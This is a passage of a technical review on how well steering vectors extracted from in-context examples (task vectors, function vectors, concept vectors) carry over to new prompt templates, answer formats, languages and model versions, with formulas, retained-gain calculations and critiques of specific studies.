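# How well steering vectors taken from in-context examples carry over to new prompts, languages and model versions

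## What is a steering vector taken from in-context examples, and what does it mean to move one?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given the text "big → small, hot → cold, early → late, dark →", a capable model will usually continue with "light", even without an instruction to name opposites. Each completed pair is a demonstration. The unanswered input at the end is the query, and the fixed wording and punctuation around the inputs and outputs (here arrows and commas) form the template. A query with no demonstrations, such as "dark →" by itself, is a zero-shot prompt.

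Somewhere between reading the pairs and answering "light", the model has to form an internal state that represents the task. In 2023 two research groups independently found that they could copy such a state out as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and put it back while the model processed a zero-shot prompt. The model then did the task without the examples. A vector that changes a model's behaviour in this way is called a steering vector. It is an extracted vector if it is taken from the model's activations on demonstrations rather than trained.

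It is much clearer that these vectors work than what they represent. An antonym vector might represent only "give the opposite", in which case it should work in any prompt that leaves room for an opposite. It might also represent something closer to "after an arrow, following a run of short English adjectives, give the opposite", in which case a change of layout could stop it from working. Telling these apart requires taking a vector from one setting and using it in another. Nearly all such experiments use open-weight models with about 2 to 70 billion parameters and tasks with very short answers, and it is an open question how far their results apply to other models and tasks.

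### The residual stream, attention heads and injection

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every layer so far. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model used often in this literature, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 28 layers.

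Each layer contains attention heads, and their job is to move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted mix of information from their residual streams, and adds the mix to the stream of the token in hand. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer, 448 in all. The rest of the layer, a small network known as a multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately. At the last token of the prompt, the stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore

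$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. The model turns the final value of $h$ at the last token into probabilities for the next one. Since only heads carry information across positions, whatever the last token's stream contains about the demonstrations has come through them.

Because the residual stream is a sum, we can add another term to it. Injecting a vector $v$ means replacing $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + v$ at a chosen layer and token position, usually the last token, and letting the remaining layers run as normal. Some methods multiply $v$ by a strength first. Injection doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when we stop adding the vector.

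### Copying the state: the task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, take their vector directly from the residual stream. In their running example, which maps foods to colours, the model answers "Yellow" after "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replace "Corn" with a dummy query before saving the state at the last arrow, because with "Corn" in the prompt, that state may already contain information about corn by the middle layers.

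1. Write the demonstrations, followed by a query unrelated to the coming test, such as "Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Start a fresh run on "Corn →" alone, and at layer $L$ overwrite the state at the arrow with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers finish and read off the answer.

They choose $L$ by testing each layer on held-out examples. In all seven of their models (2.8 to 30 billion parameters), the best layer is somewhere in the middle. Over 18 tasks with single-token answers, the procedure keeps around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while a zero-shot prompt alone reaches only 10 to 20%. The vector can also override demonstrations. When the examples in the prompt changed verbs to the past tense and the experimenters patched in a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave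 the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Step 3 replaces a state, whereas most later methods add a vector to one. Overwriting $h$ with a saved state $s$ is algebraically the same as adding $s - h$. In practice, though, overwriting erases whatever the model had computed from the new prompt at that position, so the token there no longer matters, as Hendel and colleagues note. An added vector combines with that information, which changes when the template changes.

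### Summing a few heads: the function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first tried a cruder version of this. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J. Adding it at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked at individual attention heads to get a stronger vector.

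The first step is to record what each head normally does during the task. For a task $t$ with a set of prompts $P_t$, the mean output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

For antonyms in GPT-J, $P_t$ holds 100 prompts of ten demonstrations each, with "Q:" before every input and "A:" before every output. The model answers all 100 prompts correctly.

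Most of the 448 heads have little to do with the task, so the next step is to find those that do. Here Todd and colleagues use shuffled-label prompts, in which the outputs are mixed up: "big → late, hot → small, early → cold, dark →". The words and the layout are still there, but the pairs no longer show the task. They run the model on such a prompt $\tilde p$, swap one head's output for its mean from the good prompts, and measure how far the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. This is the causal indirect effect of the head:

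$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

with $f(\tilde p)[y]$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$. If "light" has a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 once a head has its proper average back, that head scores 0.07.

They average the score over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, rank the heads and keep the top ten, a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of those ten:

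$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Every task uses the same list of heads, and only the averages differ. Ranking the heads takes about 200,000 runs, one per head per shuffled prompt, hence the interest in shortcuts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) ranks heads by how far their output departs from a corpus average. This method needs a single forward pass, and the resulting vectors do about as well as those from the longer ranking.

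GPT-J gives the right answer on 48.2% of zero-shot prompts when the antonym function vector is added at layer 9, roughly a third of the way up. That is about double the rate with the plain average. The test uses only words whose antonyms GPT-J finds when given ten demonstrations, but including the other words changes the result little.

An antonym vector cannot be a simple shift in meaning from one word to its opposite. Suppose adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave "small". Adding $v$ again would have to give "big", so $2v = 0$ and $v$ would be zero. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure which later layers carry out, and they point out that it has almost no effect when added near the top of the model, where few layers remain. A vector moved to another model may therefore not work, because the weights that carry out the procedure do not move with it.

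Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a separate vector for each demonstration in a prompt and found that a weighted sum of these closely matches the full function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected task vector acts like one extra demonstration, blended from the original ones. If a vector is a blend of demonstrations, it may well pick up whatever they have in common besides the task, such as their language and punctuation. Neither paper shows that this happens, but it would be the most natural reason for a vector to fail in a new setting.

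### Contrast pairs, and vectors found by training

In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) re-implemented the in-context vector of Liu and colleagues. As they describe it, the method uses pairs of texts, the first without the wanted behaviour and the second with it, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite. For antonyms, the first text was a word and a random string, and the second was the same word and its opposite. The experimenter runs the model on both texts, subtracts the activations and takes the main direction of the differences. This vector is added to the residual stream at every layer and token position, with a strength that the experimenter tunes. In the paper's tests, the in-context vector was better than function vectors at changing tone but worse at tasks with one exact answer.

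All of these recipes depend on how well the model itself represents the task when it sees examples. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, drop that dependence. They treat the vector as an unknown $\theta$, add it to the residual stream on zero-shot prompts, and adjust it by gradient descent to

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the right answer, over a set of training examples. The model's weights stay frozen. With one vector at one layer and position, the only things that change are the entries of $\theta$, which in a model like GPT-J would be 4,096 numbers. There are no demonstrations in the prompt, so the task comes in through the labelled answers. They report higher accuracy than extracted vectors reach, but high accuracy on the training format does not settle how such a vector behaves elsewhere. The objective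 rewards whatever works on the training prompts, quirks of their template included.

In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the mean attention head outputs from demonstrations and use gradient descent only to learn how much weight to give each head.

### Names that collide

"Task vector" had another meaning before 2023 that is still in use. Ilharco and colleagues coined the term for the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the pretrained model it came from. This difference has one entry for each weight it covers, billions in a model of this size, and applying it means editing the model. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are giving the term a second meaning. A result about moving one kind of task vector is no evidence about the other. Yang and colleagues use "task vector" as a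 general label that also covers function vectors and trained vectors.

Three papers use the abbreviation LTV for three different methods. Yang and colleagues use it for a Learned Task Vector, trained from scratch as above, and Saglam and colleagues use it for a Learnable Task Vector, the weighted sum of head outputs. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) use it for a Linear Task Vector. They use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a matrix that takes the model's final state on a zero-shot query and predicts how demonstrations would have changed that state. They add a different vector for each query, so one would carry the matrix to a new setting.

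### What can change, and what stays fixed

Moving a vector means extracting it in one setting and injecting it, unchanged, in another. The two settings can differ in six ways.

| What changes | Example | Coordinates of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | "Q:" and "A:" become "input:" and "output:" | Intact |
| Question format | An open question becomes multiple choice | Intact |
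| Language | Demonstrations in English, query in French | Intact |
| Context length | Several pages of text precede the query | Intact |
| Fine-tuning | The vector comes from the base model, and one uses it in the post-trained model | Shared at the start of fine-tuning, with no guarantee afterwards |
| Model size | From 7 to 13 billion parameters | Unrelated, and often different in number |

In the first four rows, the weights are the same before and after the move. A given direction in the residual stream therefore keeps the same relation to every later layer, so the vector is still meaningful after the move. The move can still fail because the vector is now added to a different state and the later layers do not respond proportionally.

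A change of model size removes that assurance. The residual streams of the models that Hendel and colleagues tested have between 2,560 and 6,656 entries, and vectors of different lengths can't be added. GPT-J and LLaMA 7B both have 4,096 entries, so a GPT-J vector would fit into LLaMA, but entry 17 in one is unrelated to entry 17 in the other. Elhage and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. A copy of GPT-J rotated in this way by a matrix $R$ would give the same answers to every prompt, but its antonym vector would be $Rv$, and the original $v$ would point in an arbitrary direction. There is no more reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to line up than to expect it of GPT-J and its rotated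 copy. Carrying a vector between them first requires a map from one space to the other.

Fine-tuning is an intermediate case. The new checkpoint starts from the old one's weights, so the two share coordinates at first, and light fine-tuning may hardly change them. But nothing in the architecture keeps the coordinates fixed, so one has to measure how far they have drifted.

### Measuring how much survives

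Accuracy after the move is a poor measure by itself, because the new setting may be easy or hard for reasons that have nothing to do with the vector. Retained gain corrects for this. It is the improvement that the moved vector gives, divided by the improvement from a vector made for the new setting. Suppose a model gets 10% of answers right in the new setting with no vector, 60% with a vector made there, and 45% with the moved one. The retained gain is

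$$\frac{45 - 10}{60 - 10} = 0.7$$

A value of 1 means the vector works as well after the move as it did before, and 0 means it no longer helps. A negative value means it makes performance worse.

Subtracting the zero-shot baseline matters when measuring how much of the demonstrations' benefit a vector recovers. On antonyms in GPT-J, Hendel and colleagues report 43% accuracy for the bare zero-shot prompt, 68% with the task vector and 78% with real demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore add 35 points and the vector adds 25, or 71% of that gain. Dividing the raw accuracies, 68 by 78, would give 87%. Raw accuracies can mislead by much more than this when baselines differ between templates or languages.

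Many experiments don't include a vector made for the new setting, so the only available denominator is the transferred vector's gain in its original setting. The resulting ratio is less reliable because it also reflects how difficult the new setting is. If the vector in the example had gained 70 points in its original setting, its retained gain would be 35/70, or 0.5, even though no vector made for the new setting gains more than 50 points there. Either version of the ratio is also noisy when the denominator is only a few points.

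### Moving a vector and making a new one

Papers sometimes offer a different kind of result as evidence that these vectors are general: the authors run the whole recipe again in the new setting and find that it works there too. Todd and colleagues did this across model sizes. Function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. That is good evidence that the recipe works in models of quite different sizes. It is no evidence at all about portability, since no vector from GPT-J ever went into Llama. (They tested portability separately, by using GPT-J's vectors under templates other than the original.)

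The same holds within one model. An antonym vector extracted from French demonstrations may work on French queries, but its score would be the same whether the English vector was nearly identical to it or pointed in a completely different direction. Re-extraction does supply the denominator of the retained gain, which is the 60% in the example above.

Some experiments reuse only part of the original setup. An experimenter can keep the list of ten heads but measure their mean outputs again in the new setting. This tests whether the same heads carry the task in both settings, but it doesn't test the old vector. An experimenter can also keep the vector fixed but change the layer and strength of the injection. Wang and colleagues, for instance, score a vector by its best accuracy over a sweep of layers and strengths. This is reasonable for comparing vectors within one setting, but it is a lenient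 test of portability, because someone with a vector and no labelled examples from the new setting could not run the sweep.

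## Does a vector still work when the prompt is worded differently?

In the earliest tests of portability, Todd and colleagues added every function vector about a third of the way up the model, regardless of task or prompt. They had found that this depth works well in general, and they did not search for the best depth in each new setting.

The mildest change tested kept the template but shuffled the labels in the demonstrations. Across six tasks (antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals), adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on these prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%. On zero-shot prompts, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%.

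Accuracy is much lower without the shuffled demonstrations because the vector then also has to supply the kind of answer required. Ten shuffled French words don't show which English word each one translates, but they do show that the answer should be a French word. The gap is larger for the plain average of the residual stream, which reached 79.5% on shuffled-label prompts and only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. A vector can therefore look strong when the prompt already indicates the kind of answer but be close to useless otherwise.

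Larger models gave similar results with their own vectors. Accuracy on shuffled-label prompts rose to 90.7% in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and 96.5% in Llama 2 (70 billion). On 34 more tasks, GPT-J with its vectors scored 80.4% on shuffled-label prompts and 46.1% on zero-shot prompts.

### Twenty other templates

All of those figures come from the original wording. To test other wordings, Todd and colleagues took vectors extracted from "Q:" and "A:" prompts and injected them into GPT-J with prompts in 20 other templates. Some of these use different labels, such as "question:" and "answer:", "Input:" and "Output:", or "x:" and "f(x):". Others put an arrow between input and output, or differ only in their line breaks and separators. None of the templates contains a hint about the task.

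With shuffled demonstrations, average accuracy under the new templates was 32.3% without the vector and 76.2% with it. On zero-shot prompts it was 6.2% without and 40.0% with. Todd and colleagues describe this performance as similar to that under the original template, though with higher variance. The retained gains allow a more exact comparison:

$$\frac{76.2-32.3}{90.8-39.1}\approx 0.85 \quad\text{(shuffled)}, \qquad \frac{40.0-6.2}{57.5-5.5}= 0.65 \quad\text{(zero-shot)}$$

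"Similar" describes the shuffled-label result accurately but overstates the zero-shot result, where changing the labels and punctuation reduced the vectors' benefit by about a third.

Both ratios divide by the vector's gain in its original setting, which is the weaker kind of denominator, because the experiment did not include a fresh vector for each of the 20 templates. If some of the templates are harder for GPT-J, the true retained gain is higher than 0.65. The baselines, 5.5% and 6.2%, are too close to the floor to help settle this.

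The variance deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. In the zero-shot setting, the standard deviation rose from 1.7 points under the original template to 16.7 points under the new ones, presumably because the new figure includes differences between templates as well as between random seeds. One standard deviation below the mean is about 23%, so the average over 20 templates is a poor guide to how well a vector will work with any particular one.

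### Ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues also dropped the list-like layout and put the query word into an ordinary English sentence for GPT-J to finish. They injected the vector at the last token of the sentence and at every token the model generated, and counted a success if the right answer appeared within five tokens.

Without the antonym vector, GPT-J almost never completes such sentences with an antonym. Adding the vector raised the rate from 1.5% to 55.2% after 'The word "x", means' and from 0.0% to 61.1% after "When I think of x, I usually". Of the five sentences, one about looking a word up in a dictionary had the lowest rate with the vector, at 46.0% (up from 2.7%), and the highest rate was 67.7%. These results are similar to or better than the 48.2% that the same vector achieves on zero-shot prompts in its own template. But this test is easier, because the answer can appear in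 any of five tokens and the vector is added at each one, so the results do not show that the vector produces antonyms more readily in prose. The other five tasks gave comparable results.

The most informative of the sentences is "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", because the correct completion is a synonym. GPT-J completed it with an antonym 52.7% of the time with the antonym vector, compared with 2.4% without it. The vector therefore cannot merely be strengthening a task that the prompt describes here.

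With the English–French vector, GPT-J responded to the same sentence about the word "link" with "lien" and then kept writing in French, even though every demonstration behind the vector was a single word. The example was hand-picked, so it shows only that this can happen.

Later papers tend to repeat the conclusion without the numbers. For example, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) states as background that function vectors "remain robust across prompt variations". The original figures support a weaker claim. In one 6-billion-parameter model, most of the benefit usually remained after a change of template, but the amount depended heavily on which template was used.

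### Eight phrasings for each of twelve tasks

A much larger test came in April 2026 from Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. It covers 12 tasks and six models, namely the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight templates, two in each of four styles. For antonyms, the styles look like this:

- natural: "The opposite of {X} is"
- symbolic: "antonym({X}) ="
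- question: "What is the antonym of {X}?"
- formal: "Antonym relation: {X} maps to"

A vector from each template can be applied to prompts written in the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in all.

Nadaf calls the vectors function vectors, but the recipe does not select attention heads. It works on the whole residual stream, as a task vector does, and takes a difference of two averages. For a given task, template $k$ and layer $\ell$,

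$$v_{k,\ell} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} h_\ell(D_i, x_i; k) \;-\; \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} h_\ell(x_i; k)$$

Here $h_\ell(D_i, x_i; k)$ is the state at the final token when five demonstrations $D_i$ come before the query $x_i$, all in template $k$, and $h_\ell(x_i; k)$ is the state for the same query in the same template with nothing before it. Anything that the bare template and the query words contribute to the final token appears in both averages and cancels, leaving the average change that the demonstrations make. A plain average would keep these contributions. The subtraction may be one reason why these vectors transfer well between phrasings, though Nadaf did not compare the two methods.

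To test a vector, Nadaf multiplied it by a strength, added it at the final token of each of 50 prompts without demonstrations, and checked whether the expected answer appeared in the next few tokens (five for most tasks). The table shows seven of the nine tasks on which the vectors worked at all in the base Llama-3.1-8B. The retained gains are calculated from Nadaf's accuracies.

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template | Retained gain |
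|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 1.11 |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 1.02 |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.94 |
| Capitalise | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 0.81 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 0.75 |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 0.74 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 0.35 |

These ratios have a better denominator than the GPT-J ratios. Every template is used in turn as the new setting, so the same-template column is also the average for vectors made in the new settings. The mean retained gain over all nine tasks is about 0.85.

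Antonym vectors lost no accuracy when used on prompts with a different template. English–Spanish vectors lost the most, falling from 0.833 to 0.656. Raw accuracy understates this loss because Llama already translates 56% of the words with no vector. The vectors add 27 points on the template they came from, but only ten on a different one. Nadaf attributes the loss to a few source templates that gave weak vectors to begin with.

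A retained gain above 1, as for plurals, means that vectors from other templates did better on average than the template's own vector. Six of the eight plural templates scored 1.00 with their own vector, but "{X} in plural form is" scored only 0.16, so a vector from another template could improve on it a lot. The pattern is similar in the other five models. Averaged over tasks, moving a vector to another template lowered accuracy by between 1.9 points (post-trained Gemma) and 5.8 points (base Mistral).

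The vectors worked no better in a template of the same style than in one of a different style, which suggests that they had not picked up surface features such as brackets or question marks. In base Llama, mean accuracy was 0.424 for pairs within a style and 0.438 for pairs across styles, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the six models. The test could miss a small advantage, because only eight of the 56 pairs for each task stay within a style and the comparison pools tasks whose accuracies run from almost zero to almost one. Still, the average for same-style pairs was no higher in any model, and in five of the six it was slightly lower. Nadaf concludes that the vectors hold an abstract instruction that is independent of the wording.

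### When the prompt already names the task

That conclusion is stronger than the design supports. Nadaf gave every template at least one word or phrase that identifies the task, such as "antonym", "capital" or "past tense". In an earlier, smaller study of Nadaf's, different tasks had shared the same templates, which made it hard to separate the effect of the task from that of the wording. But with the new templates, even a prompt without demonstrations contains information about the task, and some prompts, such as "What is the antonym of hot?", state it completely.

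Prompt wording seems to affect accuracy a lot even without a vector. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B on word tasks with a neutral template, "Input:" and "Output:". With no vector and no demonstrations, the model gave the right plural for 11% of nouns, compared with 51% under Nadaf's explicit templates. When translating single English words, it scored 2% into French with the neutral template and 64% into Spanish with the explicit ones. The papers use different word lists and scoring, but those differences are hardly enough to explain gaps of 40 and 62 points.

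A vector in Nadaf's experiment could have worked without specifying the task. It could have strengthened a task that the prompt already specified, or just made the model answer at once instead of continuing in some other way. For example, base Llama can name capital cities, since it scores 0.84 with five demonstrations, but it scores only 0.08 over the eight templates with no demonstrations. The low score is unlikely to come from a failure to identify the task, because "The capital of France is" leaves little doubt about what should follow. A vector that amounted to "give a short answer now" would raise the score under all eight templates, and so would seem to carry over perfectly to new wordings.

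A model's zero-shot accuracy on a task, without a vector, also predicts its accuracy with a same-template vector. Across the 12 tasks, the correlation is between 0.73 and 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf takes this as confirmation that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has rather than teach new ones. The correlation also fits the idea that vectors strengthen a stated task, but it is weak evidence for that, because accuracy with a vector starts from the baseline and an easy task is likely to be easy with or without one. There are also clear exceptions, such as antonyms, where base Mistral's accuracy is 2% without a vector and 74% with one.

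An obvious control would be to inject a vector from the wrong task. If a plural vector raised accuracy on "The capital of {X} is" as much as a capital-city vector does, then the vectors would just be making the model more likely to give an answer. If it produced plurals, or nothing useful, the vectors would have to contain the task itself. All 4,032 pairs in the study stay within one task, so the question remains open for these vectors. The nearest evidence comes from vectors extracted in other ways and from other models. Todd and colleagues used a vector to get antonyms from a sentence that calls for synonyms, and Hendel and colleagues used a task vector for one verb form to override demonstrations of another. Both results suggest that an extracted vector can determine which task the model does, but neither shows that it still can when the template changes, whether to Nadaf's explicit phrasings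 or to any others.

A separate weakness is that Nadaf reports only the best accuracy across all the layers and strengths tried for each combination of task, source template and test template. The sweep covered about 98,000 configurations per model, or more than a hundred per combination, and each was scored on 50 prompts. At an accuracy of around 0.7, a score from 50 prompts has a standard error of more than six points, so the best of a hundred scores will tend to be too high. The no-vector baseline was scored only once, so the gains from both local and moved vectors are inflated. The ratio between those gains is probably less affected.

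More importantly for anyone who wants to reuse a vector, the best score from a sweep does not show whether the same layer and strength would work for both templates. A vector would count as transferring without loss even if it needed a low layer and low strength under one wording and a middle layer and high strength under the other.

The two main experiments differ in difficulty. Todd and colleagues used templates that say nothing about the task, a single layer and no adjustable strength, and found a zero-shot retained gain of about 0.65. Nadaf used templates that identify the task and chose the layer and strength afterwards, and the average for Llama comes to about 0.85. The models and recipes also differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to these conditions. But the higher figure is good evidence only for the easier case, in which someone rephrases an explicit request. Nadaf also points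 out that the eight templates per task do not include adversarial phrasings, which are prompts deliberately worded to make the vector fail.

### Extracting and testing on the same template

The October 2026 paper by Xiong and colleagues includes another template test that is easy to mistake for a test of portability. The paper is mainly about the task operator, which replaces a single injected vector with many small corrections. For each attention head, the method records how much the demonstrations scale down what the head takes from the query and what they add in its place. It then applies the same scaling and addition when the model processes a query without demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues also ran ordinary task vectors for comparison.

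In an appendix they repeated some of the experiments with three neutral templates. For translating single words from English to French, the task vectors gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model (post-trained) | "Input:" and "Output:" | "Q:" and "A:" | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 32.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5 | 48.4 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1 | 66.4 | 64.1 |

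With eight real demonstrations, every model scored between 62% and 71% under every template, and with none, every model scored below 4%. The models can evidently do the task in all three templates, but how much of that ability a single task vector captures depends on the template and the model family. The arrow is the worst template for both Qwen models and one of the better ones for both Llama models. The test set has 128 words, so the standard error is about four points. The two-point difference between the last two columns for Llama-3.1-8B could easily be chance, but the large drop in the Qwen models could not.

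Each of these vectors was tested only on the template it came from, so the results don't show how well it would work on another. A low score on a new template wouldn't necessarily mean that a vector had failed to carry over, because a vector made for that template might also score low. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the "Input:" and "Output:" vector gets 49.2% on its own template, while the arrow vector gets only 4.7% on its own. If the "Input:" and "Output:" vector got 4% on arrow prompts, its retained gain would be about 0.85, although the denominator would be too small for that figure to be reliable.

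A vector taken from another template might also score far better than 4.7% on the arrow prompts. The low score in the arrow column could mean that the state at the arrow is a poor place to read the task from, or that the later layers respond poorly to a vector injected there. A vector from a better template would raise accuracy on the arrow prompts only in the first case. Extracting and testing on the same template can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing vectors from each of the three templates on the other two could, with the accuracies in the table as the denominators for measuring transfer.

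Task operators were much steadier on translation, at 62% to 72% in every cell. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because the operator acts across all layers, heads and kinds of token, and so does not depend on any one position in the prompt. Wording still mattered on a harder task, deleting repeated letters from a sequence. There, the operator's accuracy on Qwen3-8B fell from 65.6% with "Input:" and "Output:" to 36.7% with "Q:" and "A:" and 7.8% with the arrow. Accuracy with real demonstrations also fell, but only from 76.6% to 47.7% and 35.2%.

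### Changing the form of the answer

In all of these tests, the expected answer stays the same while the text around it changes. For example, the antonym of "big" is "small" whether the prompt has an arrow or a question mark. Cheng and Zhang (2026) instead varied the form of the answer in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, a small study of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Their method is more drastic than adding a vector. They give the model a prompt with five demonstrations of one task, replace the activations at every token of the demonstrated outputs at a chosen layer with average activations from prompts for another task, and check which task the model carries out. When the prompt demonstrated repeating a word, overwriting at layer 8 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B made the model produce the word in capitals 94% of the time. Most combinations of tasks worked much less well, and the average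 over 56 ordered pairs was 16.7%.

The authors then paired tasks that perform the same operation but write the answer differently. The transfer rate was 0% between "CAT" and "CAT.", and also 0% between "5" and "five" when the task was to give the length of a word. It was 90% between "word word" and "word, word". From this they argue that the model represents a pattern for the output, which a single full stop can change, rather than an abstract task.

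The 0% transfer rate in the full-stop result shows that the missing full stop did not carry over, but it leaves open whether the capitalising did. Cheng and Zhang count a transfer when the answer is correct for the task that the activations came from. If the activations come from the "CAT" prompts and the model still writes "CAT.", following the demonstrations in its own prompt, the scoring records no transfer, even though both tasks involve capitalising.

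The study is also hard to apply to steering vectors because it tested different positions. The paper's title refers to the finding that overwriting a single position never changed the task. The positions tested were the last token of the demonstrations and the first token of the query, whereas Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues intervene at the last token of the whole prompt, where the model is about to answer. The study's prompts also contained intact demonstrations of the competing task, which a zero-shot prompt does not.

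Cheng and Zhang's distinction between the wording of a prompt and the form of its answer still applies here. The template experiments vary only the wording, so the gains retained in them apply only to changes in wording. A multiple-choice version of the same question changes both the wording and the form of the answer, which becomes a letter instead of a word.

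## Does a vector still work when the task is posed in another form?

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the question format while keeping the relation the same, to find out how much of an extracted vector belongs to each. For example, the opposite of "unveil" is "conceal", but the right answer becomes "(d)" in a multiple-choice question that lists "conceal" fourth.

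The experimenters chose seven relations, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, plurals, past tenses, translation, categories ("apple" and "fruit") and causes ("rain" and "wet"). Each concept appeared in three formats. The first was an open-ended English prompt with five demonstrations, much like those in earlier sections, and the second was the same in French. The third was multiple choice in English with three demonstrations. Each question offered four lettered words, and the model had to reply with the letter of the correct one. The three wrong options were correct answers to other questions about the same concept. The experimenters ran 50 prompts for each concept in each format, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

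### Heads that drive the answer and heads that track the concept

Todd and colleagues chose the heads for their function vectors by activation patching, which replaces a head's output on spoiled prompts with its output from good ones. Opiełka and colleagues kept this method but averaged each head's score over all three formats instead of using only English open-ended prompts.

They compared it with representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, which ranks heads without looking at the model's answers at all.

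1. Record one head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all.
3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts show the same concept, in whatever format, and 0 if they do not.
4. Correlate the similarities with the marks.

In symbols, the score of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$s_{\ell j} = \rho\Big(\cos\big(a_{\ell j}(p),\,a_{\ell j}(q)\big),\; \mathbf{1}[\,p \text{ and } q \text{ share a concept}\,]\Big)$$

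where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of prompts $p$ and $q$. A head scores well if its output on an English antonym prompt is closer to its output on French and multiple-choice antonym prompts than to its output on prompts about plurals. Summing the outputs of the top-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

The top five heads in the two rankings do not overlap in any of the four models, and the top 20 share at most four. Short lists would rarely overlap by chance either, since Llama 8B has 1,024 heads and two random lists of 20 would share only 0.4 on average. Longer lists overlap well above chance. The two top-100 lists in Llama 8B share 28 heads, compared with about ten for random lists. So heads that track the concept are somewhat more likely than others to affect the answer, but the few that affect it most are not the ones that track the concept best. Both kinds of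 head are found at similar depths.

In Llama 70B, function vectors from prompts in the same format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, but open-ended and multiple-choice function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal. Concept vectors clustered by concept instead, though they also clustered more weakly by format, with a mean similarity of 0.55.

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the orthogonality comes from mixing heads that serve different formats by isolating three heads that ranked in the top ten for each format separately. On multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by concept, so the heads do carry information about the task. But for any one concept, their outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were still nearly orthogonal.

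### What to do with "salty"

To see what this means for steering, the experimenters built ambiguous prompts. Each contains demonstrations of two tasks, such as English antonym pairs and English-to-French translations, followed by a query that could belong to either. Without steering, the models tend to translate. The experimenters then add a vector for the other task at the last token to see whether it changes this tendency.

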